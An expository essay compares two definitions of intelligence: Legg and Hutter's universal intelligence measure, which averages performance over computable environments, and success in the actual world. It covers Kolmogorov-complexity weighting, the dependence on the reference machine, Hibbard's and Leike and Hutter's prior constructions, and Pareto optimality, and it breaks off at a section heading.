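# Two definitions of intelligence: average performance over environments and success in the actual world

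## Two definitions of intelligence and the terms they use

Psychologists and artificial intelligence researchers have defined intelligence in dozens of ways, most of which describe an ability to achieve goals in some environment. They disagree about which environments count. Some judge an agent's intelligence by how well it would do across many possible worlds, including ones it will never encounter, and others by how well it does in the actual world. These standards often rank agents the same way, because an agent that learns fast tends to do well in most worlds, including the actual one. The rankings can differ when an agent is very good at one thing and poor at everything else, like many of the machines engineers build.

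The best-known definition of intelligence in terms of many possible worlds comes from two AI theorists, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), they accept that an intelligent agent "may not be the best possible in any specific environment", especially while it is still learning about that environment. Anyone who defines intelligence as success in the actual world has to reject this, because on that definition only one environment counts, and the agent that does best in it is the most intelligent.

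### Agents, environments and value

Both definitions can be stated in terms that Legg and Hutter took from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. An *agent* is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions, such as a person, a rat or a chess program. Its *policy*, written π, is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on everything that has happened to it so far. The *environment*, written μ, is whatever the agent interacts with. A full description of an environment gives the probability of each possible response to each action, after any history. A *reward* is a number that indicates how good the agent's current situation is.

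Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate these terms with a coin game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, the player guesses how many heads will come up, and a correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, the coins and the payout rule are the environment, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. "Always guess one head" is a policy. With fair coins it wins half the time, while "always guess two" wins a quarter of the time. If the coins are bent so that each lands heads nine times in ten, guessing two wins 81% of the time and guessing one wins 18%. A player who watches for a while before settling on a guess does slightly worse than the best fixed policy in either game, but avoids being stuck with the worse guess.

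*Value*, written V(π, μ), is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ, scaled from 0 to 1. It is an average over the chance events inside that environment, so a single lucky outcome doesn't raise it. The last term, the *prior*, is a set of weights w(μ) over possible environments, which whoever does the scoring fixes before any observation. In the simplest case, the weights add up to 1.

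With these terms the averaging definition is a weighted sum over all the environments in some chosen set:

intelligence of π = Σ w(μ) · V(π, μ)

The actual-world definition needs a single term, with μ₀ standing for the environment the agent occupies:

intelligence of π = V(π, μ₀)

Legg and Hutter's version of the sum, which they call universal intelligence, includes every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. People who prefer the actual-world definition usually state it in words, as adaptation to one's surroundings or success in life.

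Each formula can be written in the form of the other. If the prior puts all its weight on μ₀, every other term in the sum vanishes, leaving V(π, μ₀). Conversely, as Legg and Hutter note, the weighted sum equals the agent's value in one composite environment, a mixture of all the others. This is equivalent to picking an environment at random according to the weights and leaving the agent in it without revealing which one it is. The algebra therefore can't settle the dispute, which is about whether worlds other than ours should carry any weight and, if so, how much.

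### A specialist and a learner

Suppose there are two agents and three environments, A, B and C. One agent, the specialist, does superbly in A but can do almost nothing in B or C. The other, the learner, does fairly well in all three.

| | Value in A | Value in B | Value in C | Average with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.575 |
| Learner | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

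The specialist's average is ½ × 0.95 + ¼ × 0.20 + ¼ × 0.20 = 0.575. The learner's average is 0.70 whatever the weights are, because it scores 0.70 in every environment. The learner is therefore more intelligent under the averaging definition with these weights. If A is the actual world, the specialist is more intelligent under the actual-world definition, because it scores 0.95 in A and the learner scores 0.70.

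Giving A more weight closes the gap between the specialist and the learner. Let A have weight w, with the rest divided between B and C in any proportion. The specialist then averages 0.95w + 0.20(1 − w), which equals the learner's 0.70 when w is 2/3. The specialist ranks first only if w is higher than that. So someone could hold the averaging definition, be fairly sure that A is the kind of world that matters, and still rank the learner first if they gave A a weight of 60%, though not if they gave it 70%.

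At exactly 2/3 the agents tie, but nobody choosing between them would consider them interchangeable. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, raise this problem for any score that is only a mean. They propose judging language models by expected performance over a distribution of tasks, which is the averaging definition with tasks in place of environments. But they point out that two models can have the same mean even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. Evaluators can't predict from the mean alone how either model would do if the mix of tasks changed, so the paper's authors want them to also look at how success declines as tasks get harder.

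The example also shows that, under either definition, an agent's score can change when the agent itself has not. If both agents move from A to B, the specialist's actual-world score falls from 0.95 to 0.20. An averaging score would stay the same after the move, but it would change if the scorer revised the weights.

Legg and Hutter use Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, as their example of a real specialist. They rank it below a very crude learning program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation and tries a random action one time in ten. The crude program would lose every serious game of chess, but it can learn simple regularities in a great many environments where Deep Blue can do nothing. They add that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

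This is a good argument for valuing flexibility but a weaker one for averaging over possible worlds, because rules change in the actual world too. A defender of the actual-world definition can say that Kasparov's flexibility helps him succeed here over the course of his life, and that this explains why it is worth having without appeal to imaginary worlds. The two definitions still differ on flexibility that is never needed in the actual world.

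### Both ideas in psychology

Neither idea began with AI. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Two of the psychologists, S. S. Colvin and R. Pintner, connected intelligence with adaptation in a 1921 symposium, as *Integrating Diverse Points of View on Intelligence* (Sternberg and Karami, 2021) recounts. Colvin considered people intelligent so far as they have learned, or can learn, to adjust to their environment, which suggests the environment they already have. Pintner instead required an ability to adapt to "relatively new situations in life".

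Some later definitions in the collection lean toward success in the actual world, and others toward performance across many environments. Anne Anastasi described intelligence as the abilities a person needs for "survival and advancement within a particular culture", and Robert Sternberg as skill in attaining whatever you want in life, within your own sociocultural context. David Fogel, an AI researcher, instead required behaviour that meets goals "in a range of environments", and Hassan Masum and colleagues required doing well at a broad range of tasks. John Horst's notion of performance intelligence falls somewhere between the two, since it requires success in a single but complicated environment. Many other definitions can't be sorted this way. Dean Simonton, for example, mentions both thriving in whatever environment people find themselves in and adapting to a wide range of them, apparently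 without seeing any tension between the two.

Legg and Hutter read the collection as support for the wide-range view. They argue that the psychologists' emphasis on learning and adaptation implies that the agent doesn't fully know its environment, so intelligence must be the ability to deal with a range of possibilities. That conclusion doesn't seem to follow. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has good reason to prepare for several, but that doesn't mean anyone should grade it on the ones it isn't in. We can judge a sailor by the actual voyage, even if the sailor also prepared for storms that never came. Colvin could have accepted everything Legg and Hutter say about uncertainty and still defined each person's intelligence by a single environment.

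A 2018 survey of experts doesn't resolve this either. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reports that Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis asked researchers and engineers to rate nine definitions. The most popular was the AI researcher Pei Wang's, with 56% agreeing or strongly agreeing. It defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while lacking sufficient knowledge and resources. The singular "its environment" resembles Colvin's view, but Wang ties adaptation more to effort than to outcome, so a system can adapt well and still fail. A respondent who agreed with Wang might have held either of the two views.

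### What a definition has to fix

Before either formula yields a number, someone has to decide which environments are in play, how much each one weighs, what the goals are, how long the agent has, and what it starts with. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, made most of these choices visible by generalising Legg and Hutter's sum:

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · τ(g, μ, T) · V(π, μ, g, T)

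The sum runs over environments μ, goals g and time intervals T. Each environment has weight ν(μ), and each goal has weight γ(g, μ) within that environment. The factor τ is 1 if the interval is a sensible length for judging that goal and 0 otherwise. A further version divides by the computing resources the agent used, so an agent scores higher if it reaches the same goals with fewer of them.

The actual-world definition still involves the first two choices, because someone has to decide how much of the actual world counts as the agent's environment. Chen gives the example of a history teacher who does well when discussing the past and poorly on questions about physics. The teacher's environment could be the history classroom, the whole school, or everything the teacher will encounter before retirement. Some researchers who tie intelligence to particular environments deal with this by summing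 an agent's results over all of them, which makes the score an average again. Chen objects that nobody can list every environment, so the ones a tester picks will always differ somewhat from the ones that matter.

Goals are harder to define in the actual world than in a game, which has a score. Legg and Hutter concede that the universe has no built-in reward for a particular agent, and they say a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that observes the state of the world and assigns the reward. For simplicity, they make goals part of the environment. This is harmless when the environments are invented, because whoever invents them can include the rewards. For a person in the actual world, someone has to decide whose goals count. Sternberg uses the person's own goals, which makes scores hard to compare. In Chen's example, a program's only goal in a puzzle game is probably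 a high score, while a human player may give up points to have more fun.

The time allowed can by itself reverse the ranking of two agents, and nothing about the agents determines how much time is right. In an example from Legg and Hutter, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36. The explorer catches up at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds it leads by 936 to 900.

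A child starts with less knowledge than an adult and makes mistakes an adult would avoid, but may learn faster. Legg and Hutter think that solving a hard problem immediately is mostly a sign of experience, and that solving it eventually may take only patience, since an agent can try everything. They therefore treat intelligence as how quickly an agent adapts and learns.

Legg and Hutter leave computing power out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, object that an agent built to maximise such a measure would compute forever and never act. They contrast the measure with Stuart Russell's earlier proposal, bounded optimality, which takes the limits of a given computer into account.

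A recent disagreement about human generality shows how much these last two choices matter. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, holds that the human brain is extremely general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reply in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems under those limits. Both claims could be true, because Hassabis assumes the brain has all the time and memory it needs, while Goldfeder and colleagues assume the limits people actually have.

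## How universal intelligence averages over all computable environments

Universal intelligence is Legg and Hutter's version of the weighted sum, with a particular set of environments and a particular prior:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity in bits, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Legg and Hutter cap the reward and leave out uncomputable environments for mostly technical reasons. Their reasons for favouring simple environments are more philosophical and have attracted more criticism.

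### Rewards and environments

An agent needs a goal, because intelligence without one would have no observable effects, and a tester needs some way to convey that goal. Legg and Hutter use rewards, as an animal trainer does. They don't want to build the goal into the agent, because that would restrict it to a single goal, or to explain it in words, because that would exclude agents that don't understand language, such as dogs. The agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, and the environment can attach reward to anything, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. One drawback is that a low score doesn't show whether the agent was bad at the task or never worked out what the task was.

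If rewards never stop, almost any agent can collect an infinite amount, so totals can't be used to compare agents. Reinforcement learning researchers usually deal with this by discounting, multiplying each reward by some factor γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 ten steps away and about 0.004 at 100 steps. An agent with this discount plans roughly 20 steps ahead. But someone has to choose γ, and for any planning horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

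Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition with no settings for testers to adjust, so they dropped discounting and admitted only environments whose rewards always total at most 1. Each environment then has its own time scale. One might give a reward of 1/2 for the first success, 1/4 for the second and so on, while another might give none for the first thousand steps. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, point out that the rule also admits useless environments, such as one that gives a reward of 1 after the first action and nothing afterwards.

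The set of environments should be as wide as possible, but the set of all conceivable environments is too wide. Most of them have no finite description, so no computer could run a test in them, and most have too little structure for an agent to learn anything. Legg and Hutter therefore require an environment's probabilities to be computable, though its actual outcomes don't have to be. For example, no program can predict a particular series of fair coin tosses, but a very short one can output the probability of heads on each toss, which is always one half.

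Legg and Hutter require environments to be computable, and they know of no physical law that this would exclude. Quantum computers, for example, solve some problems faster than ordinary computers, but they can't compute anything that an ordinary computer couldn't, given enough time. Even if physicists discovered an uncomputable process, a computable approximation of the universe would still be accurate in a very wide range of situations.

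### Why simpler environments get more weight

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Equal positive weights would add up to infinity, and weights of zero would add up to zero. Some environments have to count for more than others, but the mathematics doesn't determine which.

Legg and Hutter consider an agent trying to work out which environment it is in, when many environments fit what it has seen. They compare this to an intelligence test question that asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone says 10, because the kth number seems to be 2k. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, followed by 58. It equals 2k plus 2(k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)(k − 4), and the added part is zero when k is 1, 2, 3 or 4. You can make the fifth number anything you like by changing the 2 in front of the brackets.

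The data alone therefore give no reason to prefer 10 to 58. People choose 10 because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Test designers mark 10 as correct, which Legg and Hutter take as a sign that intelligence includes using Occam's razor. They want their measure to reward agents for using it correctly, at least on average, and this requires giving simpler environments more weight. The qualification "on average" is needed because the simplest guess is sometimes wrong, as in a banknote game they describe in which the sensible choice is fatal.

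The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome judging decisions across a wide range of environments but reject giving simpler environments more weight. They say that "simplicity" is vague and that they know of no serious foundation for believing simpler environments are more likely to be real. Machine learning researchers have good arguments for preferring simple hypotheses, but Dominitz and Manski note that these are practical arguments about computation and generalising from limited data, and don't depend on the truth being simple.

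Kolmogorov complexity largely answers the objection that simplicity is vague, because it is exact once someone has chosen a reference machine. The other objection is harder to answer. The convention that 10 is the right answer shows what people expect of a clever test-taker, but it is weak evidence about which worlds are likely. If Legg and Hutter reply that the weights are only a scoring rule and not a claim about likelihood, then agents that bet on simplicity score well because the rule gives simple environments more weight, and someone who doubts that simplicity is a good guide to the actual world has no reason to accept the score.

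### Kolmogorov complexity and the halving rule

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Legg and Hutter's example is a string of a trillion zeros. A program can print it by repeating "print 0" a trillion times, and the number one trillion takes only 40 binary digits to write. The string's complexity is therefore tiny compared with its length.

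A trillion coin tosses would almost certainly have no such shortcut, because there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of any given length can have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string, so for most strings the shortest program is about as long as the string.

The complexity of an environment, K(μ), is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. This length depends on the reference machine, since an environment with a short program in one programming language may need a longer one in another. Switching machines changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, but even a change within that limit can alter how agents rank.

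A program's weight is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. For a program of n bits, that chance is 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves the weight. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, use this idea to draw environments at random, generating symbols until a program ends and then running it. The reference machine accepts only programs that mark their own end, so no valid program is the beginning of a longer one, and the total weight can't exceed 1.

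Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about one in a million. Perfect performance in one 10-bit environment therefore adds as much to Υ as perfect performance in 1,024 environments of 20 bits each.

### From random actions to AIXI

Legg and Hutter check the formula against a series of agents whose ranking by intelligence seems obvious. A random agent comes last, at least among agents that aren't trying to fail. It still collects some reward, because some environments give high reward whatever the agent does, but it can't exploit even the simplest regularity.

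Deep Blue also does badly. Its value in chess is very high, but the formula gives chess a small weight. If the shortest program for the rules and an opponent had 1,000 bits, perfect play would add at most 2^(−1000) to the score, a decimal with about 300 zeros before the first nonzero digit. Nearly all of Deep Blue's score has to come from other environments, where it can do nothing useful.

The same arithmetic applies to the actual world if describing it takes a long program. Success in the actual world would then add almost nothing to Υ directly, and would matter mainly as a sign that the agent could also cope with simpler worlds. One way to change this, which Legg and Hutter (2007) mention in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, is to measure the length of the shortest program given background knowledge, such as the text of Wikipedia. Environments that resemble ours would then take fewer bits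 to describe.

The crude table-keeping learner ranks above Deep Blue and the random agent, but a better agent needs to remember more. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that rewards the agent only when its action differs from its previous action, so the best policy is to alternate between "up" and "down". The crude learner can't discover this policy because it doesn't record its previous action, but a learner whose table covers the last two rounds can.

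Both learners fail on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward each round. Climbing gives none, but sliding down in the next round gives 16 times the reward of resting in that round. Climbing and then sliding gives more than five times the total reward of resting twice. The learners choose the action with the best immediate reward, so they mostly stay at the bottom, while an agent that adds up its estimated rewards for the next two rounds climbs.

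Legg and Hutter argue that each of these agents scores higher than the one before, because it can learn everything the earlier one could and more. This is plausible but not quite a proof, because a table covering two rounds has many more entries to fill, so the agent learns more slowly when it doesn't need the extra memory. Legg and Veness later saw a similar effect in experiments, where their most sophisticated learner outscored the others only in long trials. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that it is usually hard to prove which of two complex agents scores higher. They don't know where humans would rank either, and suggest that people might not score much above some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses.

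AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter devised before he and Legg proposed the measure, ranks highest. It starts by giving every computable environment the weight 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation, it shifts weight toward the environments that gave that observation a higher probability. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward under the updated weights.

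No agent can score higher than AIXI, because Υ equals an agent's value in one composite environment and AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises value there. Legg and Hutter say that they derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI. AIXI's place at the top is therefore no evidence that Υ measures intelligence. The rankings lower down are better evidence, because they could have turned out wrong.

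Legg and Hutter also cite proofs that AIXI eventually does as well as possible in any environment where a general agent can do so. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter later concluded that no interesting optimality result for AIXI holds independently of the reference machine.

### Complex environments can be easy

An environment that takes a long program to describe can still be easy to succeed in. Legg and Hutter imagine an environment with very intricate relationships between actions and observations that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. The agent might never learn to predict its next observation, but doing nothing is an optimal policy. They suggest that a problem is difficult if its simplest good solution is complex, and by this standard the environment is as easy as possible.

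Hernández-Orallo and Dowe add that an agent may never meet the complicated parts of an environment. They describe one that looks very simple unless the agent takes one particular sequence of actions. If the sequence is 20 steps long and each step offers two actions, an agent acting at random has about a one in a million chance of finding the complicated part. They conclude that a difficult environment must have high complexity, though a complex one may be easy.

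Even the first half of that conclusion seems doubtful. A short program can compute the digits of π, but an agent that earns reward by predicting the next digit might see only noise. This problem would also count as easy by Legg and Hutter's standard, because a short program solves it, even though finding that program could be very hard.

Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because they apply Occam's razor to hypotheses about the world. An agent trying to identify its environment should prefer the simpler hypothesis, whether or not a plan for succeeding in that environment would also be simple. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) explores the alternative of weighting each task by its difficulty, which depends on the complexity of an acceptable policy for the task.

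### Whether trivial environments dominate the score

One objection to Υ is that the halving rule makes it mostly a measure of performance in environments too simple to require any intelligence. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that about 16 environments, with complexities of four bits or less, would have about 95% of the weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) similarly objects that the score depends almost entirely on environments with complexities of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

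The second version is less damaging than it sounds. There can be around 10^30 different programs of up to 100 bits, so they can include nontrivial environments. The weights in any prior over infinitely many environments must also have a finite total, so some finite group of environments always holds 99% of it. The objection therefore succeeds only if Υ puts most of its weight on a group that is too small or too easy, which depends on how much a short program can do on the reference machine.

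Legg and Veness generated 200,000 random environments in BF, a minimal programming language with eight basic symbols. Almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. Each long program is very unlikely, but there are so many that together they carry much of the weight. Legg and Veness found the environments with fewer than five symbols uninteresting, while many with about 30 seemed incomprehensible. This suggests that the 95% figure doesn't hold for every reasonable machine. But the evidence comes from one language, and they had already discarded programs that didn't read the agent's actions or didn't produce output, which probably removed many of the least interesting ones.

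Some trivial environments don't affect how agents rank. For example, one always gives full reward and another never gives any. Leike and Hutter note that these two prevent any agent from scoring exactly 0 or 1. But all agents get the same reward in each one, so the two environments narrow the range of scores without changing the order. They are a problem mainly for testers, who would waste time running them.

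Hernández-Orallo and Dowe have another worry, which doesn't depend on the reference machine. Suppose one agent solves every problem up to 20 bits and none beyond, while another does reasonably well everywhere. They doubt that the first is more intelligent, and point out that a genius who is clumsy with simple things would get a low score.

Legg and Hutter reply that the weights exist to reward correct use of Occam's razor. An agent that misses simple patterns isn't using it well, however impressive its other abilities. This is a good reason to give a 10-bit environment more weight than a 20-bit one, but not to give it 1,024 times as much. That ratio comes from the coin-tossing argument, and other priors also favour simplicity. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe cite C. S. Wallace's proposal for weights that fall much more slowly and still add up to 1. They also discuss Bill Hibbard's suggestion to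 leave out all environments below some level of complexity, but they see no clear way to choose the level. Without simple environments, a tester also couldn't measure weak agents.

### What nobody can compute, and what the measure leaves out

No program can calculate Υ exactly, mainly because no program can calculate K. Finding a program for an environment shows that K is at most that program's length. Showing that no shorter program exists would require checking all the shorter ones, but some of those run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. An estimate of K can therefore keep improving, with no general way to tell when it is final. Practical tests replace K with substitutes, such as measures that also count a program's running time, and they sample a limited number of environments.

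Legg and Hutter think a definition of intelligence doesn't also have to be a test. They compare intelligence to randomness, which mathematicians define as the absence of any significant regularity, even though nobody can check a sequence for every regularity. If mathematicians had instead defined randomness as passing a fixed set of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Defining intelligence by a fixed set of tests has the same weakness, since engineers can build a machine that does well only on those tests.

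Besides the example of the clever rat, Legg and Hutter have a more general argument for ignoring how much computing an agent does. They argue that adding a limit on resources to the definition would be either unnecessary or wrong. If limits on computing are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent is already subject to them. If they aren't, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to call the resulting machines unintelligent just because they used too much computation. Υ does favor agents that need less experience to learn, because they usually collect more reward.

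Universal intelligence depends only on how well the agent performs, not on how it works inside. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for human in conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. The machine seems to have no intelligence, yet someone testing only its outward behaviour couldn't tell it from a person. Legg and Hutter accept that such a table could also score highly on Υ. This doesn't trouble them, because they care about whether a machine can solve a huge range of problems, and one with a high Υ can by definition, however it works. They consider understanding and consciousness relevant only if these affect performance.

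Leike and Hutter use this kind of table to prove that computable agents can score as close as anyone likes to AIXI, which no computer can run. Their version of Υ discounts future rewards, so rewards after some step k are worth almost nothing. An agent can therefore follow a table of AIXI's actions for the first k steps, do anything afterwards, and lose very little. Even with two possible observations per step, a table for 100 steps would need more than 10^30 entries, and there is no general procedure for computing them.

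Legg and Hutter's answer to Block seems right if the question is what a machine can do. It is less convincing as an account of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence, since most people would credit the intelligence to whoever filled in the table rather than to the machine. The actual-world definition faces the same objection because it also judges an agent only by results.

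## How the choice of prior changes the score

In Legg and Hutter's formula, the tester chooses the reference machine. They thought this choice was fairly harmless because of a theorem that switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. The limit comes from the length of a translator program, which lets one universal machine run programs written for another. If the translator is 10 bits long, an environment that takes 300 bits to describe on the old machine takes at most 310 on the new one.

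This is reassuring if you care about K itself, since 10 extra bits hardly matter when compressing a million-bit file. But universal intelligence uses K as an exponent, so 10 extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024. If another environment's shortest program becomes 10 bits shorter at the same time, their relative weights change by a factor of about a million. The theorem guarantees only that an agent scoring 0.5 on the old machine will score at least about 0.0005 on the new one.

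The theorem is more useful for prediction. Suppose a predictor uses the halving rule to guess a computable sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. The complexity of the sequence limits how many mistakes the predictor makes, so switching machines adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, even if the sequence never ends. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that prediction works with any machine in this sense, but that no such theorem can exist for AIXI. A predictor learns the right digit after every guess, while an agent learns only the results of the actions it takes and may not be able to undo a bad one.

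Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can change the order of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided both machines were simple, and thought the order of their own simple examples would stay the same under any natural choice of machine. They didn't test this and had no precise account of which machines count as natural.

### A machine that favours one environment

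Unless the choice of universal machine is restricted, a tester can make almost the whole score depend on any environment they like. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) proves this by construction. For any environment μ and small positive number ε, it builds a universal machine on which every agent's score is at least half the agent's value in μ and exceeds that half by less than ε.

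The construction starts with an ordinary universal machine and changes how programs begin. For ε = 0.01, it works like this:

| How the program begins | What the new machine does | Total weight of the environments this produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the chosen environment | 1/2 |
| One to seven 0s, then a 1 | Runs forever and produces nothing | 0 |
| Eight 0s | Runs the rest of the program on the ordinary machine | At most 1/256 |

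The chosen environment now has a one-bit program, so its weight is 1/2. Every other environment needs eight 0s before its usual program, which divides its usual weight by 256. Those usual weights add up to at most 1, so the new ones add up to at most 1/256, or about 0.004.

An agent with value 0.9 in the chosen environment therefore scores between 0.45 and 0.46, and an agent with value 0.2 scores between 0.10 and 0.11. The second agent would score far lower than the first even if it were perfect in every other computable environment. Whenever two agents' values in the chosen environment differ by more than 0.02, the agent with the higher value there gets the higher score, however the two perform elsewhere.

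This machine satisfies the theorem that Legg and Hutter relied on. It can run any program written for the ordinary machine with only eight extra bits. If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue's score rises from almost nothing to nearly half, which is higher than the score of the crude learner that Legg and Hutter ranked above it.

Success in one chosen environment is therefore a limiting case of the averaging definition. As ε shrinks, the score approaches half the agent's value in μ, and halving every score doesn't affect the ranking. If μ is the actual world, and some program can describe it and its rewards, the averaging definition ranks agents almost exactly as the actual-world definition does. Only agents that are nearly tied in the actual world could swap ranks because of their performance in other environments.

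Hibbard gets this result without changing Legg and Hutter's formula, though anyone could get it by choosing a suitable prior directly. The weights are still 2^(−K), every computable environment still counts, and environments with shorter programs still count for more. The formula alone therefore doesn't rule out the actual-world ranking, and a defender of averaging who rejects that ranking also needs a reason to reject the machine used to measure program length. The proof works equally well for chess or for a game that rewards the agent for doing nothing, so it gives no reason to favour the actual world.

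Hibbard also used the construction to show that another agent can outscore AIXI. AIXI's behaviour follows from its definition, so an environment can contain a table of AIXI's first n actions and give no reward for them, but full reward to some other agent. If the early steps matter most and a machine gives this environment half the weight, the other agent scores higher. This doesn't contradict the theorem that AIXI has the highest possible score, because the theorem assumes that the agent and the measure use the same machine.

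Hibbard also questioned giving short programs more weight. Occam's razor favours short programs as answers, but an intelligence test uses programs as questions. Longer programs tend to be harder questions, so Hibbard thought they arguably deserve more weight. However, because the total weight is finite, a tester could increase the weight with length only up to some point.

### How a bad prior makes AIXI obey

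Leike and Hutter went further than Hibbard and showed that a bad prior can ruin AIXI's behaviour as well as its score. In most of their proofs, they take a prior that gives every computable environment some weight, shrink all the weights, and give the freed weight to a single environment. Every environment still has some weight, so the result still counts as a universal prior, and some universal machine produces it.

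The simplest use of the trick is to choose a prior that gives AIXI a low score. Leike and Hutter define an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever, and any other first action leads to "heaven", where the reward is 1 forever. If this environment has 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01. An agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.99, even if it behaves randomly from then on.

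One can also leave the measure alone and rig AIXI's beliefs, using what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior. The construction starts with any computable policy π, however foolish, and defines an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of all environments while the agent follows π, but sends the agent to hell the first time it deviates. The dogmatic prior gives this environment weight 1/2 and the ordinary prior weight ε/2.

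With ε = 0.01, the agent starts out about 99% confident that disobedience leads to hell. The threatening environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations for an agent that obeys, so nothing it sees while obeying can change its confidence in this false belief. Disobeying once would show that the belief is false, but the agent expects disobedience to earn less than 0.01, even assuming it would earn the maximum reward if there were no hell. It therefore keeps following π as long as it expects π to earn more than 0.01.

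In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent earns a reward for each digit it predicts correctly. Let π be a policy that gets every third digit right. With a dogmatic prior for π, AIXI also gets a third of the digits right, while an agent that guesses at random gets half. If AIXI maximized only its next reward, it would succeed at this task despite the prior, because the prospect of punishment in the distant future wouldn't affect its choices.

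Some computable policies score close to the minimum on the original measure. If AIXI has a dogmatic prior for one of these policies, it will follow that policy for as long as the rewards matter, so it will also score close to the minimum.

The other conclusion is that any computable policy scores close to the maximum under some prior. Take the policy of doing nothing. An AIXI with a sufficiently strong dogmatic prior for doing nothing will do nothing for as long as the rewards matter. It also has the highest possible score under its own prior, because every AIXI does. A machine that simply does nothing behaves almost identically, so it must have nearly the same score. (This is nearly the highest score available under that prior, which might not be a high number.)

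A third kind of prior gives every agent the same score. Suppose rewards count only for the first m steps and there are two possible actions. On the machine that Leike and Hutter construct, every program begins with m bits, one for each step, which determine whether the agent's action is swapped for the other one. Every pattern of swaps has the same weight, so on average the environment receives the same mixture of actions whatever the agent chooses. Hibbard proved a similar result for a finite set of environments with equal weights.

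These proofs show that bad priors exist, but not that a sensible tester would choose one. They also show that a "universal" prior guarantees very little about the ranking it produces.

One way to protect AIXI is to make it explore more. Leike and Hutter mention BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, whose average performance eventually approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whatever the machine. However, it has to try actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, where it performs poorly but can no longer do better. Exploration helps only the agent, and the tester still has to choose a prior for the score.

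### Comparing agents without weights

One possible way to avoid the problems with the weights is to compare policies by Pareto optimality, which doesn't use them. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal whatever its prior, which seemed to be a merit that didn't depend on the reference machine.

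Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Suppose a rival beats a policy π in some environment. The two must then respond differently to some history. A computable environment can reproduce that history and then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent does what π does next and 0 forever if it doesn't. The rival does worse than π there, so it isn't at least as good everywhere. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments" because they favor π over its rivals. They are quite simple, so excluding complicated environments wouldn't remove them.

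Across all computable environments, any agent that does better than another in some environments does worse in others. If intelligence means doing well across all of them, any ranking of agents must therefore come from the weights the prior gives to environments. Legg and Hutter's claim that a learner is more intelligent than Deep Blue amounts to a claim that the environments where the learner does better matter more.

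### Requiring short translations

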